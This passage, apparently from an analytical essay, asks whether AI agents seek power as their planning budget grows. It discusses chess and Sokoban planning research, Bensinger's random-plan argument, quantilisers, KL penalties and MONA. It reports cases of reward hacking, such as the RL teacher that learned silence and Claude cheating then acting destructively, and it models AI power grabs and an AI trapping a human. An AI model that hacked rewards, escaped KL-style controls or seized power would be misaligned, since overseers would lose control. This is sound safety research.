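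The robot's stored values came from trial and error, but an automatic response can also contain the results of planning. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes how this happens in Leela Chess Zero, the strongest neural chess engine. Leela's network takes a position, gives each legal move a probability, and predicts who will win. A search program uses both outputs to choose which lines of play to explore, returns most often to the promising ones, and plays the move it has visited most.

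Training then adjusts the network so that its probabilities match the search's visits. It does this by minimising

−Σ v(m) × log p(m)

where the sum covers the legal moves, v(m) is move m's share of the visits and p(m) is the probability the network gave it. Suppose the network gives a bishop sacrifice 10%, but the search discovers that the sacrifice wins and spends 70% of its visits there. Training pushes the 10% towards 70%. The next time a similar position arises, the network favours the sacrifice straight away, and the search can use its time to explore further.

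After enough rounds, the network plays well without search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) reports that the network reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess website Lichess using a single pass for each position. Sandmann and colleagues point out that reasoning models undergo something similar when reinforcement learning trains them on their own successful chains of thought.

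A small planning budget at the moment of decision therefore limits an agent less than it seems to, because the agent may be reusing the results of searches that ran during training. But distillation can store only what those searches found. If none of them found a successful power grab, there is no such plan to store, although the network might still assemble one from parts it learned separately.

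### Networks that learn to look ahead

Some networks also appear to plan internally. Jenner and colleagues examined Leela's network in about 22,500 chess puzzles that it could solve but a weaker network could not. They changed each position slightly, such as by adding a piece, so that the best move was different. They then copied the network's internal activity for one square of the changed board into its processing of the original board. If the copy disrupted the answer, the original activity for that square had held important information.

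The square where the player's next piece would land, two turns ahead, was unusually important. Replacing its activity in one of the later layers had an average effect equivalent to cutting the correct move's probability from 50% to 13%, compared with about 37% for the most important of the unrelated squares. A simple classifier could also read the best move two turns ahead from the network's activity with 92% accuracy. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and consider alternative lines, though how much it does so depends heavily on the position.

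Leela's network learned from a search program, so it doesn't show that planning can arise without planning in training. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a cleaner example, an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets and can easily get a box permanently stuck. The agent learned by trial and error, without a search program or an explicit model of the game.

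Bush and colleagues found that the agent's internal activity represented, for each square, whether the agent would later step onto it or push a box off it, and in which direction. Together, these predictions formed a route. The agent extended its routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and replaced those that wouldn't work. When the researchers made it stand still for five steps before moving, the routes improved.

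Bush and colleagues also edited the agent's routes in 200 specially built levels, changing its activity to represent a longer path instead of the shortest one. The agent then walked the longer path in 90% to 99% of attempts, depending on which layer they edited. Similar edits made it push a box the long way round in 56% to 81% of attempts. Random edits of a similar size worked at most 34% of the time on average. This is strong evidence that the agent used the routes to choose its actions. However, Sokoban rewards planning, and Bush and colleagues say it is still unknown whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

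These findings make it harder to distinguish a planner from a collection of rules of thumb. In the corridor example, lookahead depth and the learned value of the key were separate settings, but a trained network's weights can encode both, so a developer can't prevent an agent from planning just by leaving out a search program. The internal planning that researchers have found is still fairly short, though. A plan for taking control from people would presumably need to be far longer than seven moves of chess.

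### When caution overrides a plan

A network can also find a plan and then not use it. Sandmann and colleagues identified the move that each layer of Leela's network ranked highest. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, an earlier layer ranked the winning move highest, but the final output was a different move. The internal lookahead worked much as it did in the puzzles the network solved, but the last few layers shifted the output toward safer moves.

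Most of these puzzles (87%) required a sacrifice, which gives up material now for a win later. When the researchers adjusted the network's activity so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 72% of them. In a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the same adjustment let the network solve 519 it had previously missed but made it fail 129 it had previously solved, so giving threats more weight sometimes helped.

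The caution was probably good policy in most training games. This is a clear example of a learned rule of thumb holding back a bold plan that the network had already worked out. But restraint in chess means protecting your king and usually keeping your pieces, which is closer to self-preservation than to deference. An AI system that learned similar caution about the real world might avoid a risky power grab but still be reluctant to give up access or accept shutdown. The caution also had less effect when the full engine had time to search, because enough search recovered the winning moves.

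### Local rules and learned restraint

One reason to doubt that habits lead to power-seeking is that they are tied to particular situations. The robot's value of 7.29 applies to picking up a keycard at a particular desk, and the robot has no corresponding value for an administrator's password. Outside familiar situations, learned rules often produce behaviour that serves no purpose. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that the part of the agent that estimates value rated the spot beside the final wall most highly. When they made the wall passable, the part that chooses actions took the agent through it all 114 times that the agent got there. An agent like that is unlikely to carry out a power grab, which requires responding sensibly to a series of new situations.

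Training can store restraint in the same way, and a habit of restraint can be more dependable than restraint based on a calculation. Suppose an inspector catches the robot a quarter of the times it takes a card without permission, and immediately deducts 40 from its reward. The average penalty is 10, so the value of taking the card falls from 7.29 to −2.71 and the robot leaves it alone. If the inspector later goes away, a planner that notices will start taking cards again, but the robot that relies on its stored value won't, because nothing prompts it to reconsider.

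But the habit of taking resources arises more easily than the habit of leaving them alone. Training rewards taking a resource whenever it helps with a task, even if nobody intends this. For training to penalize a gain, somebody has to detect it and judge it excessive. An agent might also learn a narrower rule, which is to leave cards alone only when an inspector is nearby.

Those who expect habits to generalise can reply that large networks learn features that many situations share, rather than storing a separate number for each situation, and "gain access first" might be one of those features. The agent in the keys-and-chests game pursued keys in new mazes, so it had learned something more abstract than a route. A system trained on thousands of computing tasks, in which passwords, permissions and accounts all came before success, could learn something even more abstract and apply it to a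 kind of access it had never seen. The keys-and-chests experiment didn't test that, because the keys in the new mazes were the same kind of object as before.

It is also hard to predict which feature a network will carry over to new situations. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It picked the gem 89% of the time, so it had generalised by colour rather than shape. An agent might similarly learn to seek things that look like passwords rather than things that give access.

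### Evidence that would separate the two views

An experiment could vary both whether the agent has met a resource before and whether the resource is any use in the current task. The predictions differ as follows:

| What the agent learned | Familiar, useful | Familiar, useless | New, useful | New, useless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A local habit | takes it | takes it | ignores it | ignores it |
| An abstract rule, "gain access first" | takes it | takes it | takes it | takes it |
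| To plan | takes it | leaves it | takes it | leaves it |

The new, useless resource is the most informative test of the view that computational limits strengthen power-seeking, because an agent that takes it is seeking access beyond what it was trained on and what it currently needs. To test for learned restraint, the experimenters could add a version in which training penalises taking one kind of resource, and check whether the agent also leaves other kinds alone.

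An agent might ignore a new resource because it can't work out how to use it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tries to account for this by first testing an agent's basic abilities, then changing its surroundings in ways that keep the task equally difficult. It also examines the agent's internal activity for information about its goal, before and after the agent reasons.

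Giving an agent more time to think would also help distinguish planning from habit. Bush and colleagues' agent made better plans when it had longer to think, so a planner that took a useless card because it was rushed should stop taking it when given more time, while an agent acting from habit should keep taking it. Editing the agent's internal activity would be a more direct test. If an agent stops taking a password once researchers remove its representation of what the password will later open, it was taking the password as part of a plan.

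## Would plans drawn from a human-like model include extreme power grabs?

A language model trained on human text can propose plans like those people write. An agent built on the model can then pick one that looks likely to work, so it doesn't have to search blindly or rely on habit. People seldom respond to a difficult task by trying to take over a country, so a human-like model should seldom suggest it. But an agent that rejects every plan that would fail may be left with a plan most people would never carry out.

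### Bensinger's random plan

In April 2023, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argued that the danger lies in plans rather than in the minds that make them. He imagined picking a plan at random from everything that can be written in a formal language, with shorter plans more likely, and knowing only that it would achieve some extremely ambitious goal, such as whole-brain emulation (a detailed computer simulation of a human brain). Bensinger claimed that carrying out the plan would very probably kill everyone.

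His reason was that a plan to invent brain emulation is more likely to succeed if it also includes gathering as many resources as possible and removing anyone who might interfere. He expected AI systems to resemble random plans more than the plans of a civilisation of brilliant humans, though he admitted neither is a good approximation.

One reader objected that a plan to take over the world might be longer than a plan that just does the task. If each extra binary digit halves a plan's probability, as is usually assumed when shorter plans are favored, a successful plan that needs 20 more digits for the takeover is about a million times less likely than the plan without it. Takeover plans could still be the majority of successful plans drawn if there were enough of them. Bensinger didn't try to count them, but there may be many, because a plan that secures overwhelming power may work even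 if many of its details change.

### Most goals or most plans?

Turner replied that any such claim assumes a way of selecting plans. Selecting by length is one assumption about how an agent thinks, and selecting only plans that involve no lying would be another.

Turner also separated two claims that people often conflate. Instrumental convergence is the claim that an agent would seek power for most of the goals it might have. Success-conditioned convergence, as Turner calls it, is the claim that most of the plans that achieve a given difficult goal are dangerous. Bensinger's claim is about most plans, so theorems about most goals, including Turner's own, don't establish it.

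Turner accepts that the world limits what an agent can do. If you stand in a hallway between a room of apples and a room of bananas, and each room has a one-way door, you can't have both fruits. But the doors don't determine which room you enter. Similarly, the world determines how much less likely a safe plan is to succeed than a dangerous one, but whether the agent accepts the lower chance depends on how it chooses plans. The danger lies entirely in the task only if no safe plan exists, as with the goal of torturing everyone forever.

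Turner thinks a weaker version of the claim might be true. Training that strongly rewards success could produce agents that choose dangerous plans, partly because so many successful plans are dangerous. This is a prediction about what training produces, and it depends on which plans the trained system tends to come up with.

### How success changes the odds

We can replace Bensinger's length weighting with a human-like base distribution, the probabilities that a model trained on human text gives to plans before any selection for success. Suppose an agent keeps drawing plans from the model until it finds one that would achieve its goal. By Bayes' rule, the probability that this plan is a power grab is

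P(grab | success) = pg / (pg + (1 − p)s)

- p is the probability that the model proposes a power grab.
- g is the probability that a power grab would achieve the goal.
- s is the probability that an ordinary plan would achieve it.

If one plan in a million is a power grab, and one grab in ten succeeds, then one plan in 10 million is a successful grab. If ordinary plans succeed once in 10,000, grabs are about 0.1% of all successes. If ordinary plans succeed only once in 100 million, grabs are about 91% of successes, even though the model generates them no more often.

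| Ordinary plans succeed | Grabs among successes, if 1 plan in a million is a grab | If 1 plan in a billion is a grab |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 1 in 10 million | 50% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100 million | 91% | 1% |

The dispute is over how often the model proposes power grabs, how much better they work than ordinary plans, and how strongly the agent selects for success. People who expect human-like models to be safe tend to emphasise the low rate of proposals, while Bensinger emphasises the other two factors.

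The 91% figure depends on keeping g at 10% while ordinary plans become almost hopeless. That is plausible if the obstacle is other people, or a shortage of money that a grab would end. It is much less plausible if the obstacle is scientific, because an agent that took control of a country would still have to work out how to emulate a brain. Suppose the grab succeeds one time in ten, and the extra resources then raise the research's chance of success 100-fold, from 1 in 100 million to 1 in a million. This makes g 1 in 10 million, and grabs make up about 0.001% of successes.

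The calculation also assumes that the agent can tell which plans would succeed. Suppose it wrongly approves one in every million failing plans. In the case where 91% of working plans are power grabs, most of the plans it approves would then be failures, and only about 9% would be power grabs. An agent that judges plans poorly is therefore less likely to choose a grab, unless the plans it wrongly approves tend to be grabs. The agent would also need to draw about 9 million plans on average to find one that works, which may exceed its planning budget.

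### Limiting how hard the agent selects

A designer could limit how strongly a system selects for the best plans, rather than hope that ordinary plans work. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced Jessica Taylor's work on quantilisers, which sample from the top fraction q of a base distribution instead of taking the best option. Her abstract gives the example of a system told to make money on the stock market but given no reason to avoid causing a crash.

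The safety guarantee follows from how a quantiliser samples. It discards every plan outside the top fraction q and divides the probabilities of the rest by q, so that they add up to 1 again. No plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. As long as harm is never negative,

expected harm of the quantiliser ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the base distribution

If one plan in a million is a grab and q is 1%, the quantiliser chooses a grab at most one time in 10,000. This holds even if every grab gets a top score and the designer has specified the goal badly. Taylor also proved that no other method can guarantee a better result if all you know about the harm is a limit on its average under the base distribution.

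An agent that draws k plans and takes the best has a similar limit, with k in place of 1/q, because it can't choose a grab that isn't among the k. A small planning budget therefore keeps rare plans rare, whatever the agent wants. (The result on retargetability that Turner and Tadepalli prove for quantilisers doesn't help here, since it assumes that every option starts out equally likely.)

The guarantee is weakest for the tasks that worry Bensinger, because ordinary plans for them rarely succeed. Accepting only successful plans amounts to setting q to the fraction of plans that succeed. If one in 10,000 ordinary plans succeeds, the bound on power grabs is about 1%, compared with 0.1% in the table. If one in 100 million succeeds, the bound is more than 100%, so it provides no guarantee.

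The guarantee also weakens if the agent selects each action separately instead of choosing a whole plan at once. Suppose a grab takes six unusual actions, and the human-like model would take each one 10% of the time. The model would complete all six once in a million times. A quantiliser that chooses whole plans with q at 10% would complete them at most once in 100,000 times. But a quantiliser that uses the same q for each action could complete them every time, because the unusual action might make up the top 10% at each step.

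Making n separate selections can multiply the probability of a sequence by up to (1/q)ⁿ. To limit this factor to 100 over 20 steps, q would have to be about 79% at each step, so the agent could reject only the worst fifth of its options each time. If the harms on different days add up, daily selection still multiplies the total harm by no more than 1/q. The larger factor, (1/q)ⁿ, matters when harm requires a particular combination of actions, as a power grab usually would.

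*Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where a trusted base distribution would come from and how a designer would choose the level of risk. Selecting harder increases the risk while performance seems to improve, until the system fails, possibly without warning. A quantiliser also has no special reason to build the same limit into any new agent it creates. In a discussion on Forethought's newsletter, one participant said that how to train a quantiliser at all is an open problem.

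### The case that imitation is safe

Without any selection, an imitator should attempt power grabs about as often as the people it imitates. Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that a sufficiently advanced imitator would therefore be very unlikely to cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let everyone die if they did. A system that took control and let everyone die would be easy to distinguish from a person, and training pushes an imitator to be as hard to distinguish from a person as possible.

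Bensinger had anticipated this kind of argument, writing that you don't have to be a cloud to predict clouds well, so a system that predicts people well could work in a very unhuman way. Eliezer Yudkowsky, also of MIRI, has argued that a system able to simulate a person reasoning about how to achieve a goal must contain that kind of reasoning somewhere. If so, that reasoning process might find that controlling people would serve its own goals.

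Cohen and Hutter reply that a system can contain a planner without being controlled by it. Suppose an imitator simulates someone planning to send emails in order to manufacture computers. The simulated plan is a list of actions stored in memory, and no emails go out unless some other part of the system sends them. The imitator also has to simulate human planning, which they call "a bit lazy", rather than planning that uses every available resource.

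David Krueger, another AI researcher, suggested that "achieve X optimally" might be a simpler description of skilled human behaviour than "achieve X as a person would". An imitator might then learn the simpler rule and take control to make sure of X. Cohen and Hutter answer that even people who work obsessively hard don't take over the world as a precaution, so a good predictor would learn the difference.

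The argument is persuasive about pure imitation, but its conclusion is narrow. People have never taken control of everyone, but they have often seized control of countries, and a faithful imitator might occasionally try that too. If it tried in one task out of a million, and a company ran it on 10 million tasks a day, we should expect about ten attempts a day, though most would presumably fail.

Cohen and Hutter also say their reassurance doesn't extend to reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term, because developers train those to be as competent as possible rather than as human-like as possible. Developers commonly train a model to predict human text first, and then use reinforcement learning to make it more useful.

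### Staying close to a predictive model

To stop the second stage from changing the model too much, developers often penalise the new policy for departing from the old one. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(new ‖ base) = average of ln(new probability / base probability)

The divergence is an average over the new policy's actions, measured in nats. A policy that always does something the base model would do once in a million times has a divergence of ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8 nats. For a quantiliser the divergence is ln(1/q), so a limit of 10 nats allows as much selection as picking from the top 1/22,000 of the base distribution.

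Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this penalty can fail when the base model only predicts what trusted people would do. Suppose those people would never sabotage a rival. If the penalty compared the new policy with the people themselves, any chance of sabotage would make the divergence infinite. But a predictor that allows for uncertainty in situations outside its training data might give sabotage a probability of one in a million. A policy that always commits sabotage would then diverge from the base model by only 13.8 nats.

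They prove a version of this for an ideal predictor that considers every computable explanation of its data and gives shorter explanations more weight. For any explanation of how the trusted people behave, there is another that agrees with it until some unprecedented event happens, and then predicts behaviour that earns nearly the maximum reward. The data can't rule out the second explanation, because the event hasn't happened yet. If the second explanation is 20 bits longer, it has about a millionth of the first one's weight.

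The agent can wait for the event and then switch to the high-reward behaviour. The switch adds roughly 20 bits, or 14 nats, of divergence from the predictor. Continuing the behaviour adds little more, because the predictor soon assigns high probability to the new pattern. The total divergence has a limit that doesn't depend on how long the agent continues. More training data barely helps, because some simple event will always be new. The complexity of the simplest event that has yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit.

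This theorem shows that a KL penalty may permit a power grab that the agent has already found, but a small planning budget could still keep the agent from finding one. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that a bounded agent will attempt a grab. Its predictor is an idealisation that nobody could run, and the high-reward policy in the proof comes from searching through possible policies. That search takes very little code to describe but could take an astronomical amount of computation.

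### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues also tested whether reinforcement learning would exploit a real language model in this way. Their agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral played the student. A separate program scored how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. Mixtral was also the base model, and they limited the agent's total divergence from it to 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

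With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply scored 0.5 for being neutral. The agent also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies into each conversation. It used most of its budget on the first few empty replies, because after those Mixtral itself predicted more of them. With 10 nats, the agent moved towards the same behaviour but did so less reliably.

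GPT-3.5 compared the conversations and rated the original model's teaching better than the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time and better than the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time. Longer conversations did not reduce the proportion of silences, even though they lowered the average divergence per word. This matches the problem with repeated selection, where modest changes allowed at each step can add up to a large one.

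The researchers doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 would have a teacher who keeps answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the agent was further from human behaviour than its 10-nat budget suggests. But a silent teacher isn't seeking power, and silence is about the simplest behaviour possible. The experiment supports the claim that selection can amplify simple behaviour that isn't human-like, but doesn't show that it could as easily amplify a power grab, which needs many correct actions in a changing situation.

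Their proposed remedy is a more pessimistic imitator. It compares several plausible explanations of how people behave and gives each action the lowest probability found in any of them. If three explanations put the probability of sabotage at 1%, 0.1% and zero, the imitator uses zero. Where the explanations disagree, the resulting probabilities add up to less than 1, and the agent asks a person for help with the remaining probability. An agent that stays close to this imitator is, with high probability, at least as close to the trusted people themselves.

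Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version, and it would limit how far the agent could surpass people. It rules out only what the trusted people would never do, so the designer's choice of whom to trust matters.

### Personas and single goals

In January 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* that people who make the usual case for AI power-seeking mistake a vague argument about incentives for a proof. He wrote that they assume a model pursues one narrow goal and works out all its methods from that goal. According to Amodei, models instead pick up a wide range of human-like motivations, or "personas", from the text they learn to predict. Later training mostly selects among these personas, and it can also teach a model how to carry out its tasks, so the model doesn't have to derive its methods from its goals.

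If that is right, a model's plans should stay closer to the human base distribution than Bensinger expected. But Amodei doesn't think this makes models safe. Some human characters are violent or paranoid, and fiction contains many AIs that rebel. He suggests that a model could seek power because of its personality, without working out that power is useful, much as some people enjoy the idea of being an evil mastermind more than anything a mastermind might achieve.

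An Anthropic experiment shows how a persona might take over a model's behavior. Researchers told Claude not to cheat, then trained it in environments where cheating was possible. Claude cheated, and afterwards behaved destructively in other ways. Amodei attributes this to Claude having concluded that it was a "bad person". The destructive behavior stopped when the researchers instead told Claude that cheating was welcome because it would help them understand the environments.

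Bayes' rule offers one way to understand this. Suppose a model plays a villain 0.1% of the time and an ordinary character the rest. Suppose also that one in 100 of the villain's plans is a power grab, compared with one in a million of the ordinary character's. About 11 plans in a million are then power grabs. If the villain would cheat half of the time and the ordinary character 1% of the time, cheating is evidence that the model is playing the villain. Once the model has cheated, the probability that it is playing the villain rises to about 4.8%, and roughly one plan in 2,100 is a power grab. If the instructions invite cheating, both characters cheat equally often, so cheating is no evidence of which one the model is playing and the probability stays at 0.1%.

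These numbers are invented, and a real model may not update so neatly, but they illustrate why a low average rate of power grabs in human text is only partly reassuring. The risk depends on the rate in the agent's current situation, which may include its own earlier misbehaviour.

A critic on a forum objected that Amodei had missed why people expect power-seeking. The critic argued that evidence from markets, games, biology and computer security supports the view that power is useful, and that current models don't seek much power because they are still weak. According to the critic, a system that never seeks power can't do the hardest things people want from it, and if somebody did build a capable system without that tendency, somebody else could easily build a stronger one with it.

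Another participant defended Amodei with the example of a programming agent. The agent might understand that taking over the world would make it more likely to finish a program, yet keep thinking about code, because training has shaped it to write code rather than to maximise the probability that the code exists. People, too, can accept that an argument is logical without feeling moved to act on it.

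The critic's claim is strongest for contests that the most ruthless competitor wins, because ordinary plans have little chance in them. It is weaker for programming, where ordinary plans usually work. Some very ambitious projects, including the Moon landings, have also succeeded without a takeover. But that example is only partly reassuring, because the American government already had the money and authority that a private group would have had to acquire.

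### What history can tell us

Both sides can cite human history. Cohen and Hutter point out that nobody has ever controlled all of humanity, while Amodei notes that some people have come close to taking over the world and that a fraction of people cause severe harm. None of them counts how often people attempt power grabs, and that rate would depend heavily on whom you included.

Roughly 100 billion people have ever lived. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 of them tried to seize a country, and that only a million ever had a realistic opportunity to, for example because they commanded an army or sat in a cabinet. The rate would be one in 10 million among all people, but one in 100 among those who had the opportunity. This difference matters for predictions about AI because an agent that answers customers' questions is more like people in general, while an agent that runs a country's electricity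 supply is more like the people who had the opportunity.

Some human restraint also comes from circumstances that an AI system may not share. Amodei observes that people with the skill to release a plague usually have a promising career and a lot to lose, so ability and motive seldom occur together. People who plot a coup can also expect prison or death if it fails. A model trained on human text may reproduce the resulting caution, but the reasons for it might not apply to the model. An agent that selects plans for their chance of success could discard that caution.

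Text is also a distorted record of how people behave. Historians and novelists write far more about coups than about the many officials who never considered one, so a model might propose power grabs more often than people attempt them. But most of those accounts, like the published takeover plans that Barak and Edelman point to, leave out details that a working plan would need. Cohen and Hutter note that even a faithful continuation of a story in which a superintelligence conquers the world wouldn't contain a working plan, because the story's author doesn't know one.

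## How should power-seeking change as the planning budget grows?

An agent with a larger planning budget can work out more of the steps that a successful coup would need, most of which stories about coups leave out. This suggests that power-seeking should increase with computation. But an agent that collects resources because it can't plan far ahead should collect fewer once it can, and an agent acting from habit may not change.

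### Four predicted curves

Suppose a delivery robot passes a locker with a ladder in it. Taking the ladder reduces its reward by 1. In half of all buildings, the parcel belongs on a high shelf eight steps past the locker. Delivering it there earns 10 but requires the ladder. In the other half, the ladder is useless. Three steps before the shelf, the robot has to pick the right side corridor out of many, so a robot that can't see three steps ahead gets lost even if it has the ladder.

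The table gives the share of buildings in which the robot takes the ladder.

| Lookahead depth | Search alone | Search, and knows its limits | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 3 to 7 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 8 or more | 50% | 50% | 100% |

A robot that relies on search alone ignores the ladder until its search reaches the shelf, then takes it whenever it is useful. A robot whose planning accounts for the odds and its own search depth takes the ladder every time at depths of three to seven, because the ladder is worth 5 on average and takes away only 1. At a depth of eight, its search identifies which buildings need a ladder, so it takes the ladder only in those. Option value rose and fell in the same way in the choice between two projects. The robot with a habit takes the ladder at every depth, although it too would take it only 50% of the time if an eight-step search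 could overrule the habit.

Both robots without the habit end at 50%, because a robot that can see everything relevant acts optimally. So both sides of the dispute can be right about the direction of change. More computation increases power-seeking in an agent that used to overlook the ladder and reduces it in one that used to take the ladder just in case.

Retargetability predicts the share of possible goals that favour keeping options open, not what one robot with one goal will do. If an agent can reach three outcomes by staying on and one by shutting down, the guaranteed share is 3/4. If it can reach 99 by staying on, the guaranteed share is 99%. The share therefore rises quickly as the agent becomes competent and then levels off. Deeper search raised the share for the robot in the new building, and better exploration in training should also raise it, as in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

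These curves look different if we plot them against computation instead of depth. With 10 actions at each step, a blind search needs 1,000 sequences to look three steps ahead and 100 million to look eight steps ahead. A robot that relies on search alone and starts by looking three steps ahead could therefore get a computer 10,000 times as fast and still ignore the ladder, then start taking it after one more tenfold speedup.

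Averages can hide such jumps. Suppose an agent faces many tasks, and the benefit of a resource is equally likely to lie anywhere from one to ten steps away. Each tenfold increase in computation then lets the agent foresee the benefit in another tenth of the tasks. Average power-seeking rises smoothly, even though the agent's behaviour on each task changes all at once.

### POWER in small mazes

A series of forum posts from the company Gladstone AI examines how far-sightedness changes the value of different positions. In *Instrumental convergence*, Harris and simonsdsuo (2022) calculated POWER, a measure defined by Turner and colleagues, for every cell of several small grids. They drew each cell's reward at random between 0 and 1.

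One grid is a maze with 31 open cells. With γ at 0.01, almost nothing matters except the next reward, so POWER depends on how many cells the agent can occupy one step later. It is about 0.67 in a dead end, 0.75 in a corridor and 0.80 at a three-way junction anywhere in the maze. With γ at 0.99, POWER is highest in a few central cells. A junction at the edge may be ten or more steps from the best reward, while one near the middle is never more than seven. Harris found the same shift on an irregular grid of 220 cells.

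He suggests that if value concentrates in fewer places, far-sighted agents may compete more for them. But his heat maps show only which cells have more POWER, not how large the differences are. Reversible moves hardly affect POWER, so with γ at 0.99, even cells ten steps apart differ in POWER by at most 0.1. Far-sighted agents with different goals may agree that the centre is the best place to be, but none loses much by being somewhere else.

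Later experiments added a second agent. The first, representing a human, learned an optimal policy alone in the maze. The researchers then froze that policy and trained the second, representing an AI, to do as well as possible alongside it. The agents' rewards were unrelated, but each depended on both agents' positions. With γ at 0.1, the human's POWER at one junction was 0.680 when the AI was in a nearby corridor and 0.653 when the AI was at another junction.

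Harris and simonsdsuo measured conflict by correlating the two agents' POWER across all combinations of positions. A negative correlation means that positions good for one agent tend to be bad for the other.

| | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents can share a cell | −0.54 | −0.32 |
| Agents cannot share a cell | −0.45 | −0.45 |

The correlation was negative in every version, which they take as direct evidence for instrumental convergence. They emphasise that forbidding the agents to share a cell reduced conflict between short-sighted agents and increased it between far-sighted ones. However, the far-sighted agents were never in more conflict than the short-sighted ones, and were in less when they could share cells.

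The far-sighted AI did gain a way to trap the human. If the agents can't share a cell, the AI can keep the human in a dead-end corridor by standing in the exit. With γ at 0.99, the AI's POWER was highest when the human was in that corridor and the AI was two steps from the exit. It was lower when the AI stood in the exit, because blocking the human also restricts the AI. Harris concludes that the AI benefits from being able to trap the human, whether or not it does so.

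The researchers noticed that this advantage appeared fairly abruptly somewhere above γ = 0.9, although they mention it only as an anecdote and don't show the data. This jump has a different cause from the similar one expected from search, because they varied the discount rate, not the lookahead depth. An AI with a lower γ had also worked out what blocking the corridor would lead to, but gave it less weight.

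Like the theorems, the experiments average over random goals, so they measure how useful a position is for those goals, not how often an agent with a particular goal would go there. In a comment, Harris proposed following individual agents through the maze. He expects an agent's POWER to rise as it moves to a central position and fall as it commits to its goal, perhaps to zero at the end. If he is right, an experimenter who counts an agent's resources only at the end could miss a lot of earlier power-seeking.

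### When looking further ahead makes an agent worse

An agent with more computation won't necessarily use it to plan further ahead. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) showed that an agent with an inaccurate model of the world can do better with a shorter planning horizon, even if planning further ahead takes no extra computation.

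The discount rate that defines the agent's goal, written here as γ_goal, can differ from the discount rate γ that it uses when planning. A lower γ can help by reducing the number of policies the agent might choose. For fixed rewards, these are the policies that would be optimal under at least one possible set of transition probabilities. If γ is zero and no rewards tie, there is only one, which takes the largest immediate reward in every state. The number never falls as γ rises, and with 10 states and two actions it eventually reaches at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. An agent that chooses from more policies is more likely to overfit, which means picking one that looks best only because of errors in its data.

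Jiang and colleagues prove a limit on how much reward the agent loses compared with an optimal one:

loss ≤ R(γ_goal − γ) / [(1 − γ_goal)(1 − γ)] + [2R / (1 − γ)²] × √[ln(2SAN/δ) / 2n]

- R is the largest possible reward, and S and A are the numbers of states and actions.
- N is the number of policies that could be optimal at the γ used for planning.
- n is how many times the agent has observed the result of each action in each state.
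- δ is the probability that the limit fails to hold.

The part before the plus sign is the loss from neglecting the distant future, and it disappears when γ equals γ_goal. The rest is the loss from planning with an inaccurate model, and it grows with γ. Quadrupling the data halves this second loss, so an agent with more data can usefully plan further ahead.

They tested this on 1,000 randomly generated environments with γ_goal at 0.99. The agents learned their models from 5 to 50 short runs of random actions. Losses were lowest at an intermediate γ, well below 0.99, and the best γ rose as the agents got more data.

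Another experiment by Jiang and colleagues comes closer to varying a planning budget. This time they gave the agent an accurate model of a benchmark called RockSample. The agent planned with UCT, a search program that samples possible futures, and they varied the number of samples and the number of steps in each, or depth. An intermediate depth earned the most reward at 5,000, 20,000 and 100,000 samples, but the best depth increased each time the number of samples did. A deep search with few samples covers so few of the possible futures that it can mislead the agent.

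A sensible agent would therefore choose its planning depth to suit its knowledge and computation. In Jiang and colleagues' method, the agent sets aside part of its data, plans with several values of γ using the rest, and keeps the γ that does best on the set-aside data. In their tests, this did almost as well as the best fixed γ for each amount of data. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* describes a finer-grained method from 2019, in which an agent learns where its model tends to be wrong and plans less far ahead there.

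Agents like these would plan furthest in situations they know well. A power grab would usually take an agent into unfamiliar situations, so the agent might stop searching early even with computation to spare. Even in familiar situations, it might gain little by planning further. Jiang, Singh and Tewari's *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* identifies features of an environment that limit how much an agent with an accurate model loses by planning only a short way ahead.

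This restraint lasts only as long as the agent's model is inaccurate. If an agent predicts each step correctly 90% of the time, a fixed 50-step plan works about 0.5% of the time and a three-step plan 73% of the time, so the long plan has to be worth about 140 times as much to be the better choice. At 99% accuracy, it has to be worth only 1.6 times as much. Power-seeking could therefore increase suddenly when the agent's model improves, even if its planning budget stays the same.

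An agent that cuts its search short also relies more on stored values. If those values favour money and access, a poor model could make the agent collect more of both, even while keeping it from attempting a power grab.

### Training over a short horizon

Designers can also limit how far ahead rewards count in training. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose this to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. They are most concerned about multi-step hacks, where an early action earns little by itself but makes a later reward easier to get.

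Ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces the early action because of the later reward. MONA, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", doesn't. It trains the agent to maximise only

immediate reward + approval

at each step. The approval is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn to do things that pay off in the distant future, but only if the overseer can see why they would help.

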